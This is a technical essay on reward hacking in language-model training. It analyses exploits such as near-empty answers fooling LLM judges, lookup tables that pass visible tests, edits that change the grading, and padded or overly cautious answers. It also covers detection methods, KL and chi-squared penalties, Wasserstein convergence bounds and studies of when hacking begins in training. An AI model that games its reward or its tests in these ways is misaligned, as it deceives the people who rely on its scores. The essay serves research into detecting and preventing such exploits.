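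Exploits can also be very far from ordinary answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that near-empty answers could earn reward from model judges. In one training run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while their KL divergence from the initial model rose sharply.

The best direct measurements of embedding distance come from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences, then compared its internal vectors for answers written before and after reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4 to identify the exploits, which included padded, off-topic and overly cautious answers.

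Whether the exploits stood out depended on the formula for distance. With straight-line or cosine distance, they overlapped with ordinary answers. With Mahalanobis distance, they were clearly separate. If μ is the average vector of the initial model's answers and Σ is their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance of a vector s from μ is

√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of its usual spread. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates with average 0, and the standard deviations among ordinary answers are 10 and 0.1. An answer at (10, 0) has a straight-line distance of 10 from the average but a Mahalanobis distance of 1. For an exploit at (0, 1), the distances are 1 and 10. Rescaling the coordinates therefore reverses which of the two is closer to the average.

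Mahalanobis distance separated exploits from ordinary outputs across four language models and 15 datasets, but the published comparison with the other two formulas covers one model and one dataset. The separation also depended on the special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's vectors were not reliably exploits. The method can only find unusual exploits. An assistant that answers questions about many bridges will often write both "safe" and "unsafe", so the wrong answer need not be an outlier.

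*U-Space* (2026) used 70 pairs of exploiting and genuine answers to the same tasks to find a more specific signal, a direction in a language model's internal vectors that also distinguished new kinds of exploits. In three models, the words most closely associated with this direction included "bizarre", "fake" and "grotesque". A developer could stretch an embedding distance along such a direction, much as Cao reweighted coordinates to separate negations from paraphrases.

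### The exploits under three distances

The table compares each exploit with an ordinary output for the same task. "Measured" entries follow from published results or from how the researchers constructed the case, and "reasoned" entries are inferences from the description.

| Exploit | Edit distance | Embedding distance | Behavioural distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table in place of a compiler | Far, at least 5,000 lines (measured) | Probably far, since the code has a different structure (reasoned) | 0.03 on visible tests, 1 on hidden tests (measured) |
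| A few lines that change the grading | Near (reasoned) | Near (reasoned) | Zero under the altered grading, often far otherwise (reasoned) |
| Shortcut that also passes the hidden tests | Moderate (reasoned) | Moderate (reasoned) | Zero on all tests (measured), above zero on other inputs (reasoned) |
| Padded, off-topic or overly cautious answer | Usually far (reasoned) | Far by Mahalanobis distance, not clearly separate by straight-line or cosine distance (measured) | Moderate, since the reader learns less (reasoned) |
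| Rewording that changes the score | From one word to most of the text (measured) | Cosine of at least 0.7 for three kinds of rewording (measured) | About zero (reasoned) |
| One inserted word that earns a bonus | One word (measured) | Near (reasoned) | Near, with almost no difference in sentiment scores (measured) |
| Near-empty answer | Far, since under 30 tokens remain (measured) | Probably far (reasoned) | Far, since it solves nothing (reasoned) |

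More than half of the entries are inferred rather than measured, because the studies aimed to detect or prevent exploits and seldom compared distances. The measured entries are enough to show that the kind of distance doesn't by itself determine whether an exploit is close to ordinary outputs. Changing the tests moves the compiler exploit from one end of the behavioural scale to the other, and changing the formula makes the chat exploits outliers.

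### What a small shift implies about harm

Let U(z) be the true value of an output z, meaning the quality that the reward was supposed to measure. Let Lip(U) be the largest change in U per unit of distance between two outputs. Dividing U by Lip(U) gives a 1-Lipschitz function, so the dual form of W1 implies that

change in the average of U ≤ Lip(U) × W1.

In the bridge example, U is 1 for the honest answer a and its paraphrase c, and 0 for the exploit b, which differs from a by one word in 200. Suppose 0.4 of the probability moves away from a. The average of U falls by 0.4 if it moves to b and doesn't change if it moves to c. The table shows the bounds under each ground metric, using the same illustrative distances as before.

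| Ground metric | Lip(U) | Bound if 0.4 moves to the exploit | Bound if 0.4 moves to the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 200 | 0.4 | 48 |
| All distinct outputs 1 apart | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Embedding | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

A bound of 48 is useless for a quantity that can change by at most 1. The W1 for the move to the exploit is 0.002 under edit distance, but this small value is not reassuring because multiplying it by 200 gives 0.4.

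In this example, edit distance never gives a better bound than the 0–1 distance. Any two different 200-word answers are at least 0.005 apart, so W1 is at least 0.005 times the total variation. An edit of that size can change U from 1 to 0, so Lip(U) is at least 200. The product is therefore at least the total variation, which already bounds the change in any quantity between 0 and 1. The same is true of any metric under which two outputs at the minimum distance have the best and worst values. A developer with such a metric may as well count how often the answers change.

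The bound is no better in the coding cases if U is the pass rate on the hidden tests and the distance uses the visible ones. The lookup table and the reference compiler are 0.03 apart and differ in U by 1, so Lip(U) is at least 33. The database program and its reference are at distance zero but differ in U by 0.65, so Lip(U) is infinite and no bound exists.

If U is smooth, the bound combines well with the convergence theorem. Suppose the first refit changes the parameters by s. Each later change is at most ρ times the one before, so the stable model is at most s/(1 − ρ) from the starting point. The average value under the stable model's policy therefore differs from the starting value by at most

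Lip(U) × ε × s/(1 − ρ).

With Lip(U) = 1, ε = 1, s = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the whole process can lower the average value by at most 0.2. A developer would want this kind of guarantee, but it requires measuring Lip(U) and ε with the same metric, and nobody can calculate Lip(U) without knowing the value of outputs the policy might write in future.

### Convergence when the judges approve the exploit

The loss-induced distance d* gives the smallest convergence factor of any ground metric, but it depends on the judges' labels. In the bridge example, the judges might trust the exploit's confident tone and label it 1 instead of 0.

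Both answers now have the same label and the same loss gradient, so d*(a, b) = 0. Moving probability from one to the other adds nothing to the Wasserstein distance under d*, so ε and ρ are both zero. The average label is 1 whatever the policy outputs, so one refit from any starting point gives θ = 1, where the policy outputs only exploits, and later refits stay there.

The guarantee is correct because the reward model is stable and fits its data perfectly. But a and b differ in value by 1 and are at distance zero under d*, so Lip(U) is infinite and the value bound gives no protection. With mistaken judges, the system settles immediately on the worst possible policy, whereas with accurate judges it never settles but the policy is honest every other round.

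Judges who are only sometimes mistaken give similar results. Let q be the fraction of exploits they approve and h the share of honest answers, so the average label is h + q(1 − h). Since raising θ by 0.1 lowers h by 0.4, a refit multiplies a small deviation by 4(1 − q), as long as the policy still writes both kinds of answer. With average labels, the theorem's condition under d* is 4(1 − q) < 1, which holds when the judges approve more than 75 per cent of exploits.

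The example's policy writes only exploits once θ reaches 0.625. If q is higher than that, every refit gives a θ of at least q, so the policy writes only exploits and the next refit gives exactly q. If q is lower, refitting moves away from the stable model unless it starts there. So in this example, convergence from a typical starting point is a sign that the judges are usually wrong.

For a bound on harm, the best distance between two outputs is the difference in their true values, |U(z) − U(z′)|. The argument is the same as for d*, with values in place of gradients. The two distances can disagree in either direction, so convergence and safety require different metrics. A mislabelled exploit is at distance zero from ordinary outputs under d*, even though its true value is very different. A harmless change of style that judges dislike moves an output far under d* but leaves its true value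 unchanged.

Developers can calculate d* from the loss and the labels, at least for simple reward models, but they can't calculate differences in true value. If they could, they wouldn't need a reward model. A behavioural distance is a reasonable substitute for those differences if it measures the consequences that matter and someone checks those consequences without relying on the judges who supplied the labels.

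### Exploits near the initial model

Most developers limit the shift in a policy's outputs by penalising its KL divergence from the initial model, a method that needs no ground metric. Two results from 2024 show what this penalty can and can't guarantee.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves that exploits can occur even when the divergence is small. The paper studies methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons. Its counterexample has three possible responses, and the data contain many comparisons of the good ones but possibly only one that involves a bad one.

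Human choices are partly random. If two responses differ by 1 in true reward, the standard model of preferences implies that people choose the worse one about 27 per cent of the time. The single comparison may therefore favour the bad response by chance, in which case training makes that response more probable. Rashidinejad and Tian show that the resulting policy has at least a 10 per cent chance of falling short of the best available one by more than 0.15, when true rewards lie between 0 and 1. For DPO, this holds for any strength of penalty and any number of comparisons from two upwards.

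They responded with a method that gives less weight to responses with little data and gradually adjusts untrustworthy labels. It beat DPO by up to 13.0 and 11.5 percentage points on two chat benchmarks. Their counterexample does not rule out guarantees based on divergence, because it allows the compared responses to come from a source other than the initial model. If the initial model supplies those responses, its common outputs are also the ones with the most data.

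*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a lower bound on true reward. It assumes that the proxy reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. The base policy could be the language model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a lower average true reward than the base policy had.

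Their bound uses the χ² divergence. For single answers, if P is the base policy's distribution and Q is the new policy's, then

χ² = (the sum over outputs z of Q(z)²/P(z)) − 1.

Dividing by P(z) makes it expensive to favour outputs that the base policy rarely produces. With gains in reward measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the theorem states that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

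In this example, a base policy writes a good answer 50 per cent of the time, a weak answer 49 per cent and an exploit 1 per cent. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The correlation between true and proxy reward is 0.92, so the proxy looks excellent. The table shows three ways training might change the policy.

| Change | Probability moved | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
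|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 from weak to good | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 from weak to exploit | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything to the exploit | 0.99 | 99 | 2.85 | −1.02 | −1 |

The first two changes improve the proxy by the same amount. The move towards the exploit is the smaller of the two in total variation but about six times as large as the other in χ², because the base policy rarely produced the exploit. The bound correctly gives no guarantee of improvement for that move. For these numbers, the bound is exact in the second row and nearly exact in the third.

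For an agent that takes many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply χ² to the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions over the whole run, because small differences in single actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy rewarded for saving money gave slightly less insulin at each step, and the patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on differences between action probabilities can give a general lower bound on true reward.

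Their experiments support the distinction. In the diabetes simulation, the base policy's true reward was about −73,000, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. A KL penalty on actions restored it only to about the base level, while a χ² penalty on occupancy raised it to −48,000. In a test with a language model that gives single answers, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancies, and χ² did slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81, with 16.37 for the base policy).

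The theorem requires r to be positive and the base policy to give some probability to every output the new policy can produce. Language models usually meet the second condition in principle, but χ² can still be very large. If the base policy writes a text once in a million answers and the new policy writes it once in a hundred, that text alone adds about 100 to χ².

The first condition is harder to check, because r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. A developer can estimate r from judged samples of the base policy's outputs, but the estimate measures agreement with the judges. If the judges approve the bridge exploit, the estimate will be too high, and the bound may imply an improvement that doesn't occur. Refitting also changes the proxy, so the developer has to estimate r again in each round.

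Since χ² has no ground metric, it also penalises harmless changes. If a policy used to write a faithful paraphrase 1 per cent of the time and the original otherwise, and now writes each half the time, χ² is about 24. The shift would be zero under a behavioural distance.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* encountered this difficulty in a word-guessing game played by a half-billion-parameter model. The study compared policies by how much could be learned about each one from the original policy's recorded games, a quantity that falls as χ² rises. It was 0.00 for every exploiting policy tested and 0.03 for the best honest improvement, both too low for a reliable estimate. None of six divergence-based statistics met the study's test for distinguishing exploits from harmless changes of similar size.

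The strongest exploiting policy solved 64.5 per cent of games, up from 53 per cent at its starting point, but took so many more guesses that its score for fast solutions fell from 0.245 to 0.207. This policy is an improvement if U is the share of games solved, but an exploit if U is the score for fast solutions.

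## Can any ground metric make a strong optimiser's outputs change smoothly?

In Example 3.4 of Perdomo and colleagues' paper, repeated refitting never converges. A model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error (y − θ)². The outcome y is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 if θ is above 1/2. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so the refit predicts 1. The outcome is then 0, so the next refit predicts 0, and the predictions alternate forever with the largest possible error in every round. Farina and Perdomo complete the example by setting y = 1 at θ = 1/2. No stable model exists. Of all predictions, 1/2 has the lowest loss on the outcome it produces, but refitting to that outcome replaces it with 1.

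No ground metric can make the theorem useful here. Two models, one just below 1/2 and one just above, can be arbitrarily close, but the outcomes they lead to are always d(0, 1) apart, so ε cannot be finite. The output of a policy that always writes the highest-scoring text also jumps whenever a different text gets the highest score. A policy that optimises less strictly can change smoothly, and if it does and texts have a maximum length, it changes smoothly under every ground metric.

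### Cutoffs in schools and medicine

Jumps like this can occur wherever people act on a prediction only if it crosses a cutoff. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a dropout warning system that Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. The system estimated each middle-school student's probability of graduating on time and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk. A tiny change in such a model can move a student into another category, and extra help from the school may then change the outcome. Farina and Perdomo report that the likelihood of graduation in Wisconsin's public schools jumps at the cutoff. Their other paper, on minimising deployments, gives the example of physicians who treat only patients whose predicted risk is above a certain level. Farina and Perdomo call the continuity assumption "provably false in many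 practical applications", and their own guarantees don't require it.

A cutoff makes the whole distribution jump only if many people cross it together. If 50,000 students have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising every score by 0.001 moves about 50 of them, or 0.1 per cent, across the cutoff. Example 3.4 is extreme because everyone has the same score, θ.

### Why the metric cannot remove a jump between texts

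Texts of bounded length form a finite set, though a huge one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ texts of 200 tokens. Any metric on a finite set has a smallest distance m between two different outputs and a largest distance M. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, prove that in this case

m × TV ≤ W1 ≤ M × TV.

The total variation is the smallest amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Every transport plan moves at least that much over a distance of at least m, which gives the lower bound. Some plan moves exactly that much and moves none of it further than M, which gives the upper bound.

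Now take a second metric with largest distance M′. Multiplying a sensitivity under the first metric by the largest ratio of the second metric to the first gives a bound under the second, and this ratio is at most M′/m. The largest ratio in the other direction is finite for the same reason, so either every metric gives a finite ε or none does. For example, two different texts of up to 200 words have a word-level edit distance between 1 and 200, so the edit-distance sensitivity is between 1 and 200 times the TV sensitivity.

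The constants can still determine whether ρ is below 1, as in the paraphrase example, where the values ranged from 0 to 120. They can also be enormous, because an embedding may place some pair among the 10⁹⁴⁰ texts extremely close together, which makes m tiny.

### A policy that always picks the top score

Suppose the exploit b overtakes the honest answer a as θ passes 0.5. Two models a distance h apart, on either side of 0.5, then produce outputs that are d(a, b) apart, so ε must be at least d(a, b)/h. With the edit distance of 0.005, this bound is 5 when h = 0.001 and 5,000 when h = 0.000001. With the behavioural distance of 1, it is 1,000 and 1,000,000. The bound is 200 times smaller under edit distance, but under either metric it grows without limit as h shrinks.

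*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that such jumps occur in general when the best action is not unique. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small increase in the reward for one of them makes it the only best action. Splitting the probability evenly among k tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because the same small increase then moves (k − 1)/k of the probability, which is 90 per cent for ten tied actions.

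The highest available score changes smoothly even though the policy doesn't. If every text's score changes by at most 0.01, so does the maximum. Texts a and b have equal scores when the policy switches from a to b, so a developer who watches only the average reward would see no jump.

The outputs of a greedy policy on a finite set stay exactly the same between ties, and any change at a tie is a jump. The policy therefore has a finite ε only if its outputs never change.

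A pseudometric can set the distance between two different outputs to zero, so a jump from one to the other adds nothing to the measured change. This is harmless if the policy switches from the honest answer to a paraphrase with the same label. If the labels differ, no finite β exists. The dangerous case is again an exploit that the judges approve, because ε is then zero under d* even if the policy switches every answer from honest to exploit.

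### Continuous actions and unlimited texts

The equivalence of metrics can fail when the set of outputs is infinite. Suppose a controller chooses a dose a to maximise the reward −(a − θ)². The greedy policy always chooses θ. Under Euclidean distance, W1 between the policies for θ and θ′ is |θ − θ′|, so ε = 1. Under TV, any two different doses are at distance 1, however close they are, so no finite ε exists. Gibbs and Su point out that the lower bound in their theorem fails because an infinite set may have no smallest positive distance between its points. The features of credit applicants in the simulation by Perdomo and colleagues also change continuously, which is why Euclidean distance works well there.

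A greedy policy's output can jump even when actions are continuous. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and if the two routes have equal rewards, a tiny change in the reward can switch the best steering angle from one side to the other. Under Euclidean distance, the chosen action changes smoothly when a single reward peak slides, but it still jumps when the maximum switches between two separate peaks.

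Texts of unlimited length cause the opposite problem. The smallest word-edit distance between different texts is still 1, but the largest is unbounded. Gibbs and Su cite a distribution that puts probability 1/n at distance n from the rest. As n grows, TV falls to zero but W1 stays at 1. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) uses the same construction. A language model would fit this example if it gave a rambling answer of about n words once in n attempts.

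Sensitivity can be infinite under edit distance but finite under TV. Suppose raising θ by 0.1 moves 0.1 of the probability to rambling answers, which have n words with probability proportional to 1/n². Their average length is infinite, so W1 under word edits between the old and new output distributions is also infinite, while TV is 0.1. In practice, developers cap the length of answers, which restores a finite bound, though with a constant as large as the cap.

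### When a jump is small enough to ignore

Refitting can behave well without a finite ε. Suppose W1 between the data of two models is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ + η, where η allows for a jump. Following the same steps as the convergence proof gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖ + βη/γ.

If ρ is below 1, the gap between successive models eventually falls to about βη/(γ(1 − ρ)) or less. The models may never stop changing, but the changes are small if η is small.

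The choice of metric affects this bound even on a finite set. Suppose a pump gives a dose of θ/2 milligrams, rounded to the nearest 0.01. Under Euclidean distance, ε = 0.5 and η = 0.01, so with β = γ = 1, successive models end up within about 0.02 of each other. Under the 0–1 distance, every change of dose counts as a jump of 1, so the bound is useless.

No metric helps in this way with the exploit in the bridge example, because η is d(a, b) and β is at least 1/d(a, b). Their product is therefore at least 1, which is the full range of θ.

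Many separate exploits may hinder convergence less than one that works everywhere. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions, each with an honest answer labelled 1 and an exploit labelled 0, and the greedy policy switches to the exploit at a different θ for each question. If these switching points are 0.002 apart, each jump moves only 0.001 of the probability. Refitting then has ρ = 0.5, and successive models end up within about 0.002 of each other. If all 1,000 questions have the same switching point, refitting can alternate forever, as in Example 3.4. A shared switching point is more likely if the exploits have a common feature, such as a confident tone, that the reward model scores the same way everywhere.

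### How much a softer policy changes

Under the usual KL penalty, a policy maximises its average reward minus τ times its divergence from a reference policy π₀. The coefficient τ is also known as the temperature. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective, which is

π(z) proportional to π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/τ),

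where r(z) is the reward for output z. As τ approaches zero, this policy approaches the greedy one. At any positive τ it has a finite sensitivity, provided that the gradient of r with respect to θ never exceeds some length G.

1. Take any set A of outputs, and let p be its probability. If θ moves in some direction at unit speed, the reward for each output changes at a rate between −G and G.
2. Differentiating the formula for π shows that p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(g₁ − g₀)/τ. Here g₁ is the average rate of change of the reward over outputs in A, and g₀ is the average over all other outputs.
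3. The product p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, and g₁ − g₀ is at most 2G. So p changes at a rate of at most G/(2τ).
4. Moving in a straight line from θ to θ′ therefore changes p by at most G‖θ − θ′‖/(2τ). This holds for every set A, and TV is the largest such change.

The TV sensitivity is at most G/(2τ), and the sensitivity under any other metric is at most M times that. Xu proves a similar bound for agents that act repeatedly and receive a bonus for randomness. That bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − c), where c is the discount factor, so at c = 0.99 it is 100 times larger.

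Under the 0–1 distance, β is the largest difference B between the loss gradients of two outputs. Refitting a strongly convex reward model against this policy therefore converges whenever

τ > BG/(2γ).

This condition doesn't require measuring a distance between texts, but the policy must reach the optimum of the penalised objective. The necessary τ is inversely proportional to the curvature γ.

### The bridge example at two temperatures

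The reward model in the bridge example gives both answers the same score, so we have to make an assumption about how the policy responds to it. Let the exploit's lead in the policy's total reward be θ − 0.5, as if a stronger pursuit of tone favoured the exploit and a fixed penalty of 0.5 held it back. If the reference policy writes both answers equally often, the probability of the exploit is the logistic function

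1/(1 + exp(−(θ − 0.5)/τ)).

Its steepest slope, at θ = 0.5, is 1/(4τ). The general bound gives the same value. Adding an equal amount to both rewards doesn't change the policy, so we can assign half of the lead to each answer, with opposite signs, which gives G = 1/2.

The refit is the share of honest answers, which is one minus the exploit's probability. Refitting therefore converges to 0.5 from any starting point if τ is above 1/4. Both cases in the table start at θ = 0.6.

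| Number of refits | θ at τ = 0.5 | θ at τ = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.168 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 0.497 | 0.0003 |

At τ = 0.5, each refit roughly halves θ's deviation from 0.5. At τ = 1/16, the slope is 4, the same amplification as in the original example, and θ eventually alternates between almost 0 and almost 1. The cycle is already wide just below the critical temperature, at τ = 0.2, where θ alternates between about 0.14 and 0.86.

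The smooth policy is a weak optimiser. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1, every other answer has reward 0, and the reference policy is correct 1 per cent of the time. The best policy is correct only 7 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5, but more than 99.99 per cent of the time at τ = 1/16, which is why developers prefer low temperatures.

### Penalties, small updates and sampling

Typical KL penalties are weak by this standard. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of training for mathematical reasoning, tested a coefficient of 0.04 as an example of strong regularisation. In the formula for the best policy, this would allow a reward difference of 1 to multiply the odds of an answer by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Yet the penalty delayed the collapse of training and resulted in much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. The policy was therefore probably still far from the optimum that the formula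 describes. (The training algorithm also rescales rewards, so the coefficient is only a rough guide to τ.)

*ARMOR* (2026) found that a policy trained under standard penalties still concentrated on a few ways of reasoning and dropped others that worked. Raising the penalty coefficient to 1.0 held back all changes, good and bad. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

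Training in small steps also smooths the policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that multiplies each output's probability by exp(ηA), where η is the step size and A is the output's reward relative to the average, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the reward stays fixed, T updates give a policy proportional to π₀(z) × exp(ηT·r(z)). This is the soft policy with τ = 1/(ηT), so stopping earlier gives a higher temperature. In the bridge example, refitting converges only if ηT is below 4.

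Rad and colleagues also show how a smooth process can have a limit that changes abruptly. They study GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let J be the probability that a checker accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In their model without a KL penalty, the share of wrong answers eventually falls to zero if J is positive and rises to one if J is negative, however close J is to zero. With a KL penalty, the long-run share changes smoothly as J passes zero.

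To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty, and corrupted the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of validation problems before training. Lowering J from 1 to 0 reduced accuracy after training from 20.8 to 13.4 per cent, and lowering J to −0.1 reduced accuracy to 0.16 per cent. They tested only one value of J below zero, so the results can't distinguish a steep slope from a jump.

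Real checkers make systematic errors, and J may not predict their effects. In the controlled experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), different patterns of systematic error led to slow learning, a plateau or a collapse, and overall error measures did not predict which. But a flawed reward doesn't always produce a runaway exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found none with test suites that accepted too many wrong programs but still favoured correct ones. The share of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat in two of three model families and fell in the third.

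Whether training finds an exploit also depends on chance, because training can't reinforce an output it never samples. If the policy writes an exploit once in 100,000 answers, there is a 45 per cent chance that none of the first 80,000 samples contains it. The average over many training runs can therefore change smoothly with θ, even though the outputs of any single run depend on whether it found the exploit. A developer usually refits the reward model on data from one run.

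### Sudden onset of reward hacking

In 2025, Xu suggested that ties in reward between actions could explain abrupt changes in behaviour, such as an assistant suddenly becoming sycophantic. The theory fits these cases, but they could have other causes, and confirming the theory would require evidence that the rewards were nearly tied.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tracks reward hacking in two models as they train on programming problems. Both models tried to cheat for about ten steps and failed. They then returned to legitimate solutions until about step 25, when they began to cheat successfully. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

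The largest set of runs is in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which reports 325 runs training models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming tasks. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit a loophole. Models that cheated more before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. Onset also depended on the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of answers per task, and it came earlier with more answers.

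The onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset in five others, the average error was 24 per cent. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the larger model's median onset with an error of 11 per cent. The simulator gradually updates the probabilities of correct, hacking and other answers, so a rapid takeover doesn't require a discontinuous process.

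Other evidence may point to a more gradual change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier work in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned more and more about its grader over a long training run. The paper tests four checkpoints from such a run, too few to distinguish a steady rise from a sudden one.

A sudden onset during training is also different from a jump in θ. Suppose an exploit starts out in one answer in a million, and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.5. Its share of answers stays below 1 per cent for 22 steps, reaches 49 per cent at step 34 and exceeds 90 per cent by step 40. Each step is a smooth update, and after any fixed number of steps the share is a smooth function of the reward.

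The sensitivity can still be high if training stops near the onset. In the same example, suppose the logarithm of the multiplier is proportional to the exploit's lead in reward. The exploit's share at step 34 is then 20 per cent if refitting the reward model shrinks that lead by 10 per cent, and 79 per cent if refitting increases it by 10 per cent.

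## How do published language-model methods choose a ground metric?

Researchers who compute Wasserstein distances over language-model outputs usually build the ground metric from vectors that a neural network has already learned, because nearby vectors tend to have similar meanings. Four methods from 2026 do this for tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time) or for whole texts. Researchers tested two of these methods with different sets of vectors and judged the vectors by how well they worked for generating text or evaluating it. They did not choose the metric for any of the four methods by checking whether reward exploits end up far from ordinary outputs.

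### A Wasserstein penalty in place of KL

In *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty in RLHF with a smoothed Wasserstein distance. They object that KL compares the two models' probabilities for each token separately, so it doesn't account for tokens that have nearly the same meaning.

In one published example, a model labels a picture of a small cat using the vocabulary "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "table". The reference model favours "cat", one trained policy favours "kitten" and another favours "table". KL is infinite for both policies because they favour words to which the reference gives no probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL, is finite but equal for both.

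Suppose instead that each model gives its most likely word a probability of 0.97 and the other three words 0.01 each. KL is then 4.4 for both policies. If the distance from "cat" is 0.2 to "kitten" and 1 to "table" (again, illustrative numbers), W1 is 0.19 for the policy whose most likely word is "kitten" and 0.96 for the one whose most likely word is "table".

In the actual method, the cost of moving probability between two tokens is the Euclidean distance between their vectors in the reference model's embedding table, which stays fixed. At each position in a response, the penalty compares the next-token distributions of the policy and the reference model after the same preceding text. Computing W1 exactly at every position would take too long, so Na and colleagues use

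smoothed distance = the smallest value of (average cost of P − H(P)/λ) over all transport plans P.

Here H(P) is the entropy of the plan, which is larger when the plan spreads probability over more pairs of tokens. As λ grows, the smoothed distance approaches W1. Na and colleagues set λ to 100 and compute the penalty as follows.

1. Let Cᵢⱼ be the distance between tokens i and j, and compute Kᵢⱼ = exp(−λCᵢⱼ) for every pair.
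2. The best plan has the form Pᵢⱼ = uᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ. Start with every u and v equal to 1. Adjust u so that the plan's row sums match the policy's probabilities, then adjust v so that its column sums match the reference model's, and repeat. This is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, and 10 repetitions were enough for summarisation.
3. The penalty for token i is φᵢ = (1/λ) log uᵢ. Whenever the policy writes token i, subtract τφᵢ from its reward, where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

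(The paper prints a minus sign in front of 1/λ, but its own derivation defines u as exp(λφ), which gives a plus.)

If the reference model always writes "cat", the penalty for token i is its distance from "cat" plus (1/λ) log π(i), where π(i) is the policy's probability of writing i. (This omits a constant that doesn't affect training.) The second term is small. At λ = 100, it lowers the penalty for a token with a probability of 1 in 100 by 0.046.

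Two shortcuts keep the added training time to 2.5 per cent. Na and colleagues store distances only between each token and its 512 nearest neighbours, and treat all other pairs as infinitely far apart. They also keep only the 128 most probable tokens from each model, plus the token the policy generated, and combine the rest into one dummy token. The first shortcut breaks the triangle inequality, since two tokens can share a near neighbour without being among each other's nearest 512. Smoothing also makes the distance from a distribution to itself slightly negative. Neither problem matters much for a penalty, but the computed distance is no longer the W1 in the convergence theorem.

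### Did the choice of metric matter?

The main experiments trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold conversations. GPT-4o compared the outputs of the Wasserstein version with those of a version trained with a KL penalty, in five rounds of 50 prompts each. The Wasserstein version had a win rate of 0.608 on summarisation and 0.616 on dialogue. With 250 comparisons, chance typically moves a win rate by about 0.03, so these are probably real improvements. The advantage was smaller on summarisation with Gemma-7B (0.532) and on dialogue with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.560).

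In one test that didn't need a judge, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 8.79 per cent of 5,000 programming problems at the first attempt when trained with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.32 per cent when trained with KL, a difference of about 24 problems.

When Na and colleagues changed the ground metric from Euclidean to cosine distance, the win rate on summarisation rose to 0.644. They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of metric. But the rise is about as large as chance would produce, so the experiment may be too small to distinguish the two metrics.

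Changing the metric can also change the amount of smoothing. The scale of the metric matters here, unlike in the convergence theorem, because λ multiplies the distances. Larger distances make the transport plan sharper unless λ is reduced to compensate. Reducing λ from 100 to 10 lowered the win rate to 0.552, a bigger change than switching to cosine made.

They also built the distances for Gemma-2B from Gemma-7B's embeddings, and the win rate fell from 0.608 to 0.556. They guess that a policy works best with the geometry of its own embeddings, though this difference is also not much larger than chance could produce.

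Na and colleagues come closest to testing whether geometry matters in their comparison with total variation, which ignores the embeddings. Against KL, the model trained with a total-variation penalty had a win rate of 0.052 on summarisation and 0.376 on dialogue. However, that penalty used ratios of probabilities and no smoothing, and they attribute the poor summarisation result to unstable ratios. They don't report running their own algorithm with equal distances between all tokens, which would have isolated the effect of the embeddings.

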